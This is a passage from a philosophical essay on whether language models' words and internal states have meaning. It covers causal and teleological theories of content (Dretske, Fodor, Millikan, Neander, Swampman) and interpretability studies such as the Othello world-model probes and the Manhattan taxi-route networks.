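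This definition captures much of what seems wrong with Block's machine, but it also implies, oddly, that an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition, because longer numbers would need a bigger circuit. Choi also claims to refute Searle's point that syntax isn't enough for meaning, at least where we can specify which outputs are correct. But we can specify the correct answer to a sum written in Chinese only because people have already settled which characters stand for which numbers. The proposal therefore separates calculating from memorising without showing that the symbols mean numbers to the machine.

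### Whether a language model's words mean anything

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach a conclusion like Searle's for different reasons. They argue that words used on a particular occasion have meaning only if someone produces them with the right intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Their main example is a woman called Sita, who sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume that this is what she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though the other interpretation was easier for her listeners.

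They then extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves, and people could have adopted different conventions for using them. In Canada, "boot" means something to wear, while in Britain it can also mean the storage space in a car. A speaker's intention helps determine which conventions apply. The intention doesn't have to be conscious. Sita intends the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat".

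Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons to think that language models lack even unconscious intentions of this kind. Before a model processes a text, software divides it into common chunks of letters, which often don't match meaningful words or parts of words. Each chunk receives the same list of numbers whatever it means, so "bat" starts out the same in a sentence about caves and in one about cricket. The same network design can also learn from brain scans or protein sequences, and a language model receives no indication that its numbers stand for language. Finally, training only rewards the model for predicting the next chunk.

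The point about "bat" is true only at the start. Each layer of the network then adjusts the numbers for a chunk according to the text around it, so the two sentences soon produce different numbers for "bat". "Looking for representation and understanding inside trained models" discusses whether those numbers amount to anything like two concepts. The point about brain scans and proteins would also imply that people can't see, since cells in the visual part of the brain receive electrical pulses that carry no label marking them as coming from the eyes.

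An opposing argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss at length, starts from how people use names. Suppose that Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. In fact, Gödel proved it. Lucy has never met Peano, and her only belief about him is false, but her claim is still about him because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model could refer to Peano in the same way, because the words it learns from have a history of meaningful use.

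Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that picking up a name isn't enough. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The name now refers to the aardvark, because the person doesn't intend to go on using it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen, who had expected this objection, answer that such an intention must be very slight, since most speakers couldn't put it into words. They see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it.

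The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the link with earlier uses. It doesn't show that keeping the link requires a further intention, because the link may continue by default. A child who repeats "Peano" when asked who wrote a book on arithmetic hasn't obviously formed any intention about the name, which favours Mandelkern and Linzen. On the other side, millions of people are named "Muhammad". If a model prints that name in a letter about a credit score, the name's history of use doesn't settle which of them the letter is about.

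Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another argument against giving too much weight to the training text. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and word patterns as English, but whose words mean very different things. A model trained on its texts would have exactly the same internal numbers as one trained on English. They conclude that models respond to patterns in the words and not to what the words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept this, because the same internal state can mean different things in different surroundings, as the two-bitser's did in the two countries.

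The claim that the outputs are meaningless also seems too strong. At a railway station, a computer assembles an announcement from recorded phrases, and passengers hear that the York train will leave from platform 3. Nobody formed an intention about that sentence. Yet if the train leaves from platform 5, the announcement was wrong, and the passengers aren't pretending that it had a meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a photocopy of a book keeps the meaning its writer gave it. They deny that this helps language models, which don't copy texts unchanged, and say that readers only pretend that a competent speaker produced the output. But the announcement isn't a copy of an earlier sentence either. Its meaning comes from the conventions for the words and from the people who set up the system to use them.

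A language model's sentences can have derived meaning even if the model means nothing by them. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply, if it works, shows that the name "Peano" in a model's output refers to Peano. Lucy also depends on other people for the name's reference, but what she says expresses a belief of her own. Whether the model has such a belief is a further question, which doesn't arise for the station announcement.

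In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model has no meaning of its own, as part of a case against holding such models morally responsible. He compares them to a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because it never took the room to be at any temperature. According to Keshet, training gives models a grasp of patterns in language and doesn't aim at truth. He adds that models with cameras or microphones still tend to rely mainly on text.

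His point about training needs more support. Natural selection doesn't select for truth either. It favours whatever leaves more descendants, and yet we ended up with beliefs. What a process rewards doesn't settle what kinds of states it will produce. The comparison with the thermometer is better, but it depends on the thermometer having only one way to respond to a temperature, so that the idea of a mistake explains nothing more about it.

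### Predicting a language model

Dennett's test is whether ascribing beliefs and desires gives us that sort of further explanation. Suppose a user asks a language model that can read and edit files to repair a program, and an error message locates the fault in a file called "dates". We ascribe to the model a desire to make the program work and a belief that the fault is in "dates", and we predict that it will open that file first. If the message is out of date and the fault is really in "prices", we predict that the model will look in "dates", find nothing and then search elsewhere. If it does, we have explained several different actions by a single false belief, which we can never do with the thermometer.

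The procedure can also show that a model lacks a belief. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a model can give inconsistent answers to the same question because it chooses each word partly at random. Suppose that it gives one date for a battle when we ask formally and another when we ask casually. Ascribing a belief about the date will then predict its answers badly, and on Dennett's view it has no definite belief about the date, however confident each answer sounds. Dennett warns that language makes even people's beliefs and desires seem more precise than they are. Someone who asks for baked beans doesn't want a particular number of beans. A model that always answers in complete sentences may seem to have many more definite beliefs than its behaviour supports.

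Some philosophers have used principles of interpretation to argue that AI systems' outputs really are meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute an argument of this kind to Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who appeal to the interpretation that brings the greatest gain in knowledge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept this principle as advice about how to read a model's output, but they deny that useful readings reveal what the output means. Searle and Dennett had the same disagreement, and examples of successful interpretation can't resolve it because both sides expect the interpretation to succeed.

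Success in familiar cases isn't enough for prediction either. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what people with certain beliefs do next, so it may act as if it had a belief in ordinary situations but behave quite differently in a strange one. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, includes the suggestion that predictions from beliefs and goals should also have to hold in situations unlike those already observed. A model of the system that passed this test would probably have to reflect the causes of the system's behaviour. A commenter accepts the intentional stance as an account of how people think about agents, but asks for evidence about the system's inner workings before anyone relies on the stance to argue that AI is dangerous.

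Dennett could welcome the stricter test, since it requires more and better predictions. It also gives the machine's internal workings a role they didn't have in his original claim. Two systems might be equally predictable so far, one because it keeps track of where the fault is and the other because it repeats what programmers usually do after such a message. Moving the fault somewhere unusual or looking at what each system stores may distinguish them.

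## Whether a state's history and function give it meaning

Dennett thinks that when two interpretations of a state fit equally well, there is no further fact about what it means. Philosophers who find this hard to accept have looked for such a fact in the state's causes and history. They want to explain how a physical state can be about something without assuming that anyone already means something. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever reliably causes it, the way smoke means fire.

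The standard test case is a frog, which flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond that is usually a fly, but a frog will also swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Suppose that one state of the frog's visual system, F, triggers the tongue. If F means whatever causes it, F means "fly or pellet", and the frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. If a drifting seed also causes F, then F means "fly or pellet or seed". On this view the frog can never misperceive its prey, because anything that causes F is part of what F means.

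Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the term in logic for an "or" statement. A theory of meaning has to allow for misrepresentation, because a state that could never be wrong would only register whatever set it off. The theory therefore has to pick out which of F's causes fix its meaning. It can't define them as the ones F is about, because that is what it has to explain.

Besides mistakes, a state can have other causes that it isn't about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make someone think of a dog, and so might an electrode in the brain, but the thought isn't about questions or electrodes. The light from the fly and the image on the frog's retina also cause F, and the problem of excluding them is called the distality problem. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and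 Distality*, argue that a theory has to solve both this problem and the problem of mistakes, and they call the combined task "the hard problem".

An early suggestion was to count only the causes that operate under normal conditions. People don't mistake foxes for dogs in good light, so a fox in the fog wouldn't affect what their thought means. But the image on the retina also causes the thought in good light, so this rule doesn't settle whether the thought is about the dog or the image. Someone could also say that the thought means "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in fog, which would make the thought correct both times.

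### Three ways for a frog to be wrong

The American philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation he called indicating. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if doorbells in that neighbourhood ring only when someone is there. If squirrels began ringing doorbells because people had started making them out of nuts, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indicating therefore can't be wrong, so Dretske needed something more to explain error.

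1. Suppose that in the pond where a frog develops, only flies set off F. There, F indicates flies.
2. Because F indicates flies, some process of selection or learning gives it control of the tongue.
3. F now has the job of indicating flies, much as a heart has the job of pumping blood.
4. Hearts can fail at their job, and so can F. When a pellet later sets it off, F misrepresents the pellet as a fly.

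Dretske saw a difficulty with this. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that direct them down to mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their death. The bacteria's magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate mud with little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit their history. Similarly, F's function might be to indicate flies or to indicate small, dark, moving things.

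In 1986 Dretske replied that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. If a frog could learn to recognise flies by their buzz, their smell and any number of other signs, no fixed list of signs would describe what F indicates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports Barry Loewer's objection that learning stops at death, so the list is finite. Fodor doubted that anyone could say when learning ends and mistakes begin. If a pellet had passed the frog just before its training finished, it would have set off F too, so perhaps the frog learned "fly or pellet". By 1988 Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have meaning, but he still required it for the kind of meaning that explains behaviour.

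Fodor's own solution explains mistakes without appealing to history. He noticed that mistaken responses depend on correct ones, but not the other way round. On his account, pellets set off the frog's F only because flies do. If flies stopped setting it off, pellets would stop too, but if the frog learned to ignore pellets, flies would still set it off. So F means "fly". The dependence has to hold at a single time. Otherwise a dog's salivation at a bell, which depends on the dog having salivated at food earlier, would be a thought about food.

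It isn't clear that the dependence runs only one way. Robert Cummins's *Covariance II* discusses shrews that people mistake for mice. If shrews no longer made people think of mice, that might be because people had learned to tell them apart. But it might also be because looking like a mouse no longer made people think of mice, and then mice wouldn't either. In the frog's case, if flies evolved to be large and white, they would stop setting off F, but small, dark, moving things would still do so. By Fodor's rule, F then seems to mean "small, dark, moving thing", which includes the pellet. Electrodes are also a problem, because they could set off F whether or not flies did.

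Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, looks at what uses the state and not at what causes it.

1. Find the system that uses F. In the frog, this is the system that catches prey.
2. Ask what this system did for earlier frogs that explains why frogs still have it. It fed them.
3. Ask what had to be in front of those frogs for their response to F to feed them. It had to be food.
4. So F means "frog food there", and it is false when the frog snaps at a pellet.

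Millikan's account doesn't require F to have been reliable. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn each other, and a slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms, as long as enough of them saved beavers that dived. Her account also gives a reason to exclude retinal images from what the frog's state means, since those images don't nourish the frog. But a frog couldn't have caught its food without them, so critics doubt that this fully solves the distality problem.

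Another worry is that Millikan's answers are too specific. An infected fly does a frog no good, and neither does a healthy one if a crow is about to eat the frog, so the frog's state F might have to mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", though a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to see a red flag. Millikan accepts this result and argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since nutritiousness is invisible too.

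Karen Neander avoids this result by asking what the visual system was selected to respond to. The frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutrition, so selection can't have favoured responding to it.

| Proposal | What F means | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever causes it | fly or pellet or anything else that sets it off | no |
| Dretske | fly, or small, dark, moving thing | depends on which job F has |
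| Fodor | fly, but arguably small, dark, moving thing | depends on which link is basic |
| Millikan | frog food | yes |
| Neander | small, dark, moving thing | no |

On Neander's account, F can still be wrong, as it is when frogs with certain brain injuries try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. Her answer is closer than Millikan's to how scientists explain frog vision, because they suppose that vision represents visible features before anything hidden behind them.

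None of these proposals mentions attention or a point of view. If any of them is right, the second premise of the old argument is false, at least if being directed at an object means having a state that is about the object and can be wrong. But they don't show that the frog sees the fly in every sense Olivi cared about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, theories based on function are not usually meant to explain how we understand meanings or become conscious of them.

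### A thermostat and a robot that learns

In *Machines and the mental* (1985), Dretske wrote that he lacked many skills and much knowledge but nothing essential to being a rational agent, whereas machines "do lack something that is essential." He thought they had no access to what their symbols mean. A calculator moves its symbols around in the same way whatever meaning we give them, so their meaning explains nothing it does. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), he even denied that computers do arithmetic. He argued that they only manipulate electrical impulses to which people have assigned numbers, and that symbols carry information only if they matter to whatever is manipulating them.

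According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality III*, Dretske agreed with Searle that nobody would create a mind by building something like the Chinese room, but he thought the problem could be solved. He wanted a recipe for thought whose ingredients don't already think, just as a recipe for cake can't include a cake.

Dretske also thought that one ingredient, original intentionality, was easy to find. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his argument that even a compass has it. A compass indicates magnetic north, but it doesn't follow that it indicates the habitat of polar bears, even if they live there. This is Chisholm's substitution test again. Sentences about causes also pass the test, so it shows very little about the compass. A compass can be wrong only by the standards of the people who use it, and the direction it points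 in makes no difference to the compass.

Dretske's theory suggests how a machine could do better. In an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip controls the heating only because an engineer knew that its bending indicates the temperature and connected it up.

A hypothetical robot moves around a workshop. One of its internal states, H, varies with heat but at first has no effect on its wheels. When the robot rolls against a stove and its casing starts to melt, a learning rule strengthens the links between the states that were active and the command to reverse. After several accidents, H makes the robot reverse before it touches anything. H came to control the wheels because it indicated heat, and no engineer needed to know that H existed. If a loose wire later sets off H in a cold room, the robot will reverse, and by Dretske's standard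 H will misrepresent heat as present, whether or not anyone interprets it that way.

In correspondence with Dennett about the robot that guards a sleeper, Dretske allowed that a machine could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it couldn't have it when it was first built.

Engineers still chose the learning rule and decided that melting was bad, as a critic can point out. Those choices explain why the robot avoids certain things, but not why H is about heat.

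Copying is a harder problem. Suppose the factory copies the robot's settings into a thousand new robots. They avoid stoves just as well, but none of them has learned anything. By Dretske's standard, H means heat in the first robot and nothing in the others until they start learning. Millikan can say, more sensibly, that H means heat in the copies too, since the factory copied the settings because of what they do, which is a kind of selection. But people did the selecting, so a critic may say that the copies' meaning is derived.

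We could also switch off the first robot's learning, so that it avoided heat purely by reacting. H would still have the function it acquired, and it could still be wrong. If Dretske is right, a purely reactive system can have states that are about things because it wasn't purely reactive in the past.

### Useful mistakes

Burge thinks theories like these confuse accuracy with usefulness. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls this a "root mismatch" between errors of representation and failures of biological function. For example, an animal with an over-sensitive predator detector might become stronger and more agile by running away so often, so its false alarms would be useful despite being inaccurate. Burge says detecting predators is not in itself a biological function, because only the response to detection affects whether the animal survives.

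People may have an over-sensitive detector too. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's suggestion that we are too ready to see agents around us. Mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator does much less harm than missing a real predator.

Millikan has a good answer to the simplest version of Burge's objection, because she doesn't claim that a state is accurate whenever acting on it is useful. If the detector survived because some of its alarms saved animals from predators, an alarm raised when there is no predator is false, even if the animal benefits from the exercise of fleeing.

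But suppose the predators die out, and the detector survives for thousands of generations only because of the exercise. Some philosophers hold that recent selection determines a thing's function, which is why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying. On that view, the detector's state would gradually stop meaning "predator". Yet the animal's eyes and brain might work as before, and a scientist could explain what it sees in the same way. Burge seems right that this explanation doesn't depend on why the detector has survived. The case is less of a problem for Neander's account, which probably implies that the state represented a certain shape or movement all along.

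### A duplicate with no past

In 1987 the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp collide by chance and form an exact copy of him. Swampman walks and talks like Davidson, whose friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If meaning depends on selection or learning, he has no beliefs and perceives nothing when he first appears, even with a cup in front of him.

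Most people find this hard to believe. Part of the result is less odd than it seems, because on any view Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, since he wasn't there. But the claim that he can't be right or wrong about the cup is much stranger.

Dretske replied with a story about his old car, a Toyota Tercel. A freak storm in a junkyard assembles an exact copy of it, except that the part that looks like a fuel gauge doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Dretske argued that we can't call this part broken, though we might want to, because nothing can be broken if it was never for anything. That seems right about the gauge, but it is less convincing about Swampman, because whether he sees the cup doesn't seem to depend on what his eyes are for.

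Millikan and Neander compare their theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. A liquid could look and taste just like water without being water, and Swampman could likewise seem to have intentionality without having it. On this view, we should first find the theory that best explains real people and animals, then accept whatever it implies about Swampman. This is a fair way to treat a scientific theory, but it makes the case for a historical theory depend on how well the theory handles frogs and people, and its supporters still disagree about those cases.

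Consciousness makes the objection stronger. Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious now depends only on their present physical state. On this view, Swampman would be conscious, and if he experienced red, it would presumably seem to him that something was red. His experience would then be about something, even though he had no history to give it meaning. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that Swampman would be conscious.

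The Swampman case can also be applied to machines. A neural network, the kind of program behind language models, consists largely of a long list of numbers adjusted by training. A random number generator could in principle produce exactly the same list. The two networks would answer every question the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by examining the numbers, yet on a purely historical theory only the trained one could have states with meanings of their own. Fodor's theory doesn't have this consequence, because it makes meaning depend only on which links hold now.

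### What training selects for

Engineers train a language model on existing text, adjusting its numbers slightly each time to make the word that actually came next more probable. Training on a vast amount of text gives the model internal states that help it predict the next word.

Justin Garson has argued that selection can simply mean keeping some things and not others because of what they do, as a growing brain keeps some connections and loses others. Training a network fits that description fairly well, though it isn't quite natural selection, because it doesn't require a population in which some networks breed and others die.

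A definition of function can be too broad. Larry Wright once proposed that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there. He later conceded that this definition fails for a man who grips an electrified pole and can't let go because of the current. His grip conducts the current, which keeps him holding on, but conducting it isn't the grip's function. Wright added that the effect must also be beneficial. It is hard to say who benefits from a network's better predictions except the people who want them.

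Even if training gives a network's states functions, it isn't obvious what those functions concern. Suppose a model has a state that becomes active in text about Paris and makes "Seine" more probable after "the river". The state's function might be to keep track of Paris, or only to predict which words follow "Paris". The same problem arises with the frog. Neander's approach favours words, because the model is sensitive to text and has never encountered a river. Millikan would ask what had to be true for the predictions to succeed. That might include facts about Paris, since people write about the Seine because it runs through the city. But predictions generally succeed when they match what people write, whether or not it is true, so training also rewards a model for predicting fiction and lies.

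Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that some language models can have states that are about the world. Their title adapts Harnad's symbol grounding problem to networks, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. They distinguish five kinds of grounding, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023). They treat referential grounding, the connection between a state and the thing it refers to, as the most important. They think a model trained only on text can get referential grounding from its causal history, without the sensors that Harnad's solution required.

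Their argument relies mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers and engineers adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. If people prefer accurate answers about Paris, training can preserve a state because it helps the model give them. The state would then have a function that concerns the city and not just the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that states can also gain such functions without human feedback in limited domains. For example, a model trained on records of chess games may best predict the next move by tracking the pieces.

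This is the best reason to think that training can give a model states about the world, but feedback has its own disjunction problem. People can only reward answers that seem accurate to them. If a convincing falsehood gets the same reward as the truth, the state's function might be to produce answers that are true or look true. Training is less ambiguous when the reward depends on something other than opinion, such as whether a program the model wrote runs.

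Fodor's objection to learning also applies here. If we say that the state is about Paris because the people giving feedback wanted accurate answers about Paris, we are relying on what they meant. But a teacher can influence what someone learns without being the source of its meaning. A child who learns the word "dog" from her parents' corrections ends up with her own thoughts about dogs, because the corrections change how she responds to dogs. To make a similar case for a model, we would have to show that feedback gave it a state that varies with facts about Paris and guides its answers because it varies with those facts.

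### Meaning in language without a mind

Jumbly Grindrod's *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's theory to a model's words rather than to any thought-like states it may have. Grindrod asks whether those words meet the conditions for meaning something in a language. On Millikan's account, people keep using a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives the word its function. People keep using "Paris", for example, partly because it lets them talk about Paris. A model that has learned to use the word from human texts continues that history, so Grindrod finds it plausible that its outputs are meaningful.

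Grindrod argues that a model's words can be meaningful even if the model doesn't meet the conditions for having thoughts. An obvious objection is that if a word's history is enough to give it meaning, a parrot that says "Paris" may refer to the city too. But Grindrod accepts that there can be meaning without a mind, which gives him a good reply to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argued that the outputs mean nothing because the model intends nothing. His argument doesn't help show that a model understands what it prints.

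Coelho Mollo and Millière also avoid saying whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding could allow a model to be wrong about Paris in its own right, which neither a compass nor a station announcement can be. That difference would be important, but a single state could be about Paris without the model grasping how anything it prints about the city fits together. Similarly, if F means "frog food", the frog may still have no idea what food is.

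## Looking for representation and understanding inside trained models

A program can follow the rules of a game without keeping any record of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random will make a valid move on more than 99% of boards, because all seven columns nearly always have room.

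Good moves are therefore weak evidence that anything inside a program is about the board. Block's table of conversations supported a similar conclusion, but nobody could build it, whereas the random player can be written in one line of code.

Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, contrasts testing a model from the outside with examining its internals. Engineers can read every number in a neural network while it runs, but there may be billions of these numbers, and none of them is labeled.

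Researchers use probes and interventions to look for representations inside a trained model. A probe is a small program trained to work out some fact about the input from a network's internal state, which is the list of numbers the network has computed at some stage. In an intervention, researchers change that list partway through the calculation, let the network continue, and check whether the output changes as it should.

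### Harding's three conditions

Suppose a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in the model represents parts of speech and has misrepresented "waltzes". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for claims about what a model represents, with a test for each.

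1. *Information.* The state carries information about the property. To test this, train a probe and see whether it succeeds on new examples.
2. *Use.* The system uses that information to do its task. To test this, remove the information, leave everything else alone and see whether the model does worse.
3. *Misrepresentation.* The state can get the property wrong. To test this, find a case where the model fails, change the state to match the truth and see whether the output improves.

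In the example, changing the state so that "waltzes" counts as a noun should make the model accept the sentence.

The first condition has a mathematical form. If *Z* is the property and *h* is the internal state, the information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before we look at the state, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a square on a board is equally likely to be black, white or empty, the uncertainty beforehand is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A probe's average error, measured in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains. So if a probe's average error is 0.1 bits, the state carries at least 1.48 bits of information about the square.

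The second test is harder to carry out, because one list of numbers can carry information about many things. In the sentence "The man with the children waves at us," removing the information that "man" is singular may also scramble the model's record of which noun goes with the verb. The model would then do worse for a reason we weren't testing. Harding therefore requires an intervention to leave other properties unchanged, but admits this is hard in practice.

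Philosophers disagree about whether the third condition is needed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. That may be right if the aim is to explain how a model does its task. But the old argument also concerns whether a system does more than register its input, and a state that could never be wrong would only register it.

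### A network that learned Othello

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the same general kind as a language model on 20 million random but legal games. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the network had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it a board or the rules. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible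 opening moves, still made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the network's state. A linear probe, which only takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that state, did badly, but a more powerful nonlinear probe did well.

A powerful probe might itself be computing the board from traces of the moves. The table helps to address this concern because the same kind of probe did much worse on an untrained network, so training must have put the information into a form that the probe could use.

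| Network | Probe | Squares wrong, at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | nonlinear; black, white or empty | 25.4% |
| Trained | linear; black, white or empty | 20.4% |
| Trained | nonlinear; black, white or empty | 1.7% |
| Trained | linear; mine, yours or empty | 0.4% |

The last row comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. When they trained a probe to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", a linear probe, the simplest kind, could recover the board. This revised the earlier finding that the network's record of the board was essentially nonlinear.

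It also gives a modest example of an aspect. An unchanged black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, and the network's state represents it differently each time. The words are the researchers' labels, and the network's use of this distinction doesn't mean that it has a self.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used its record of the board by altering that record. They changed the network's internal state during the calculation until the probe's output showed, for example, a black disc on E6 where the game had put a white one. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 cases, there were 0.12 errors per case on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the state alone. They also tried 1,000 boards that no legal game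 could produce, and the average was 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler intervention. They added a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state to turn "yours" into "mine", with an average of 0.10 errors. They also erased discs, with 0.02 errors.

The network clearly meets Harding's first condition, and the interventions are strong evidence that it meets the second. The third is less certain. After an intervention, the network's internal state doesn't match the actual game and its moves are wrong in the corresponding way, as misrepresentation would predict. But the researchers caused that error, whereas Harding's own test involves repairing a mistake that the network makes by itself.

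Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's record of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. From about halfway through a game, the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier stage of its calculation than the board. As the board fills up, a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the right neighbours. Altering the record still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to combine it with shortcuts.

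In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and find that the models learned similar features. So the original result doesn't depend on one unusual network.

### Good directions from a bad map

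The random Connect-4 player shows why checking one move at a time is a weak test. Two boards can allow the same next moves but differ in what they allow much later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same situation, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations and a continuation is possible after only one of them, the model should allow it only after that one.

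Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' next turns were valid almost 100% of the time, they usually found the shortest route between two junctions, and a probe seemed to recover the taxi's current position. But the networks failed the new tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also gave much worse directions after a detour.

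Anyone who saw only the results from the ordinary routes and the probe would have concluded that these networks had learned a map of Manhattan. A probe can show that a network's state carries information about the taxi's location without showing that the network represents how the streets connect.

An Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests, but one trained on championship games did badly. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games give a network less evidence about the rules. We therefore can't infer from the original network's success what other networks will learn from less varied examples.

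In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network draws on when it learns something new. Their test, called an inductive-bias probe, looks for the kinds of rule a network tends to learn from a few examples. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did almost perfectly, even for systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the planet's mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between them.

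The predicted forces were poor. A program that searches for the best-fitting formula found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler program that had the true masses and positions.

This comparison might seem unfair, since a light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues partly met this objection by giving the network two correct force values for each solar system in the test. The masses don't change during an orbit, so the network only had to work out how the force varied with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and still didn't recover Newton's law. (They mention that another kind of network had recovered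 it in earlier work, but its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion.)

For Othello, the researchers gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on 100 examples at a time. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network like the original one scored 0.70, no better than the 0.71 of a network with no previous training on Othello. Previous training on Othello improved this score for four other kinds of network, but it made all five worse at giving different answers for different boards.

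The second measure is harder to interpret, because a person who sensibly grouped similar boards together would also score lower. A further experiment suggests that the networks grouped boards by their legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues trained some of the networks to report the whole board, and even when the reported board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

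This is compatible with the earlier probe results. A network may carry detailed information about the board and use it to predict moves, yet rely on something cruder when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The inductive-bias test measures what a network carries over to a new task, which probes and interventions on the original task don't measure.

### Whether the states are about discs

It isn't obvious what makes the network's states about discs rather than plants. A computer generated the random games, and nobody placed a disc on a board. Suppose gardeners grow two rival plants on 64 plots, and each new planting takes over the plots between it and another of the same kind. If their records followed the rules of Othello exactly, the same network would predict them equally well, and the same probes would recover the state of the garden.

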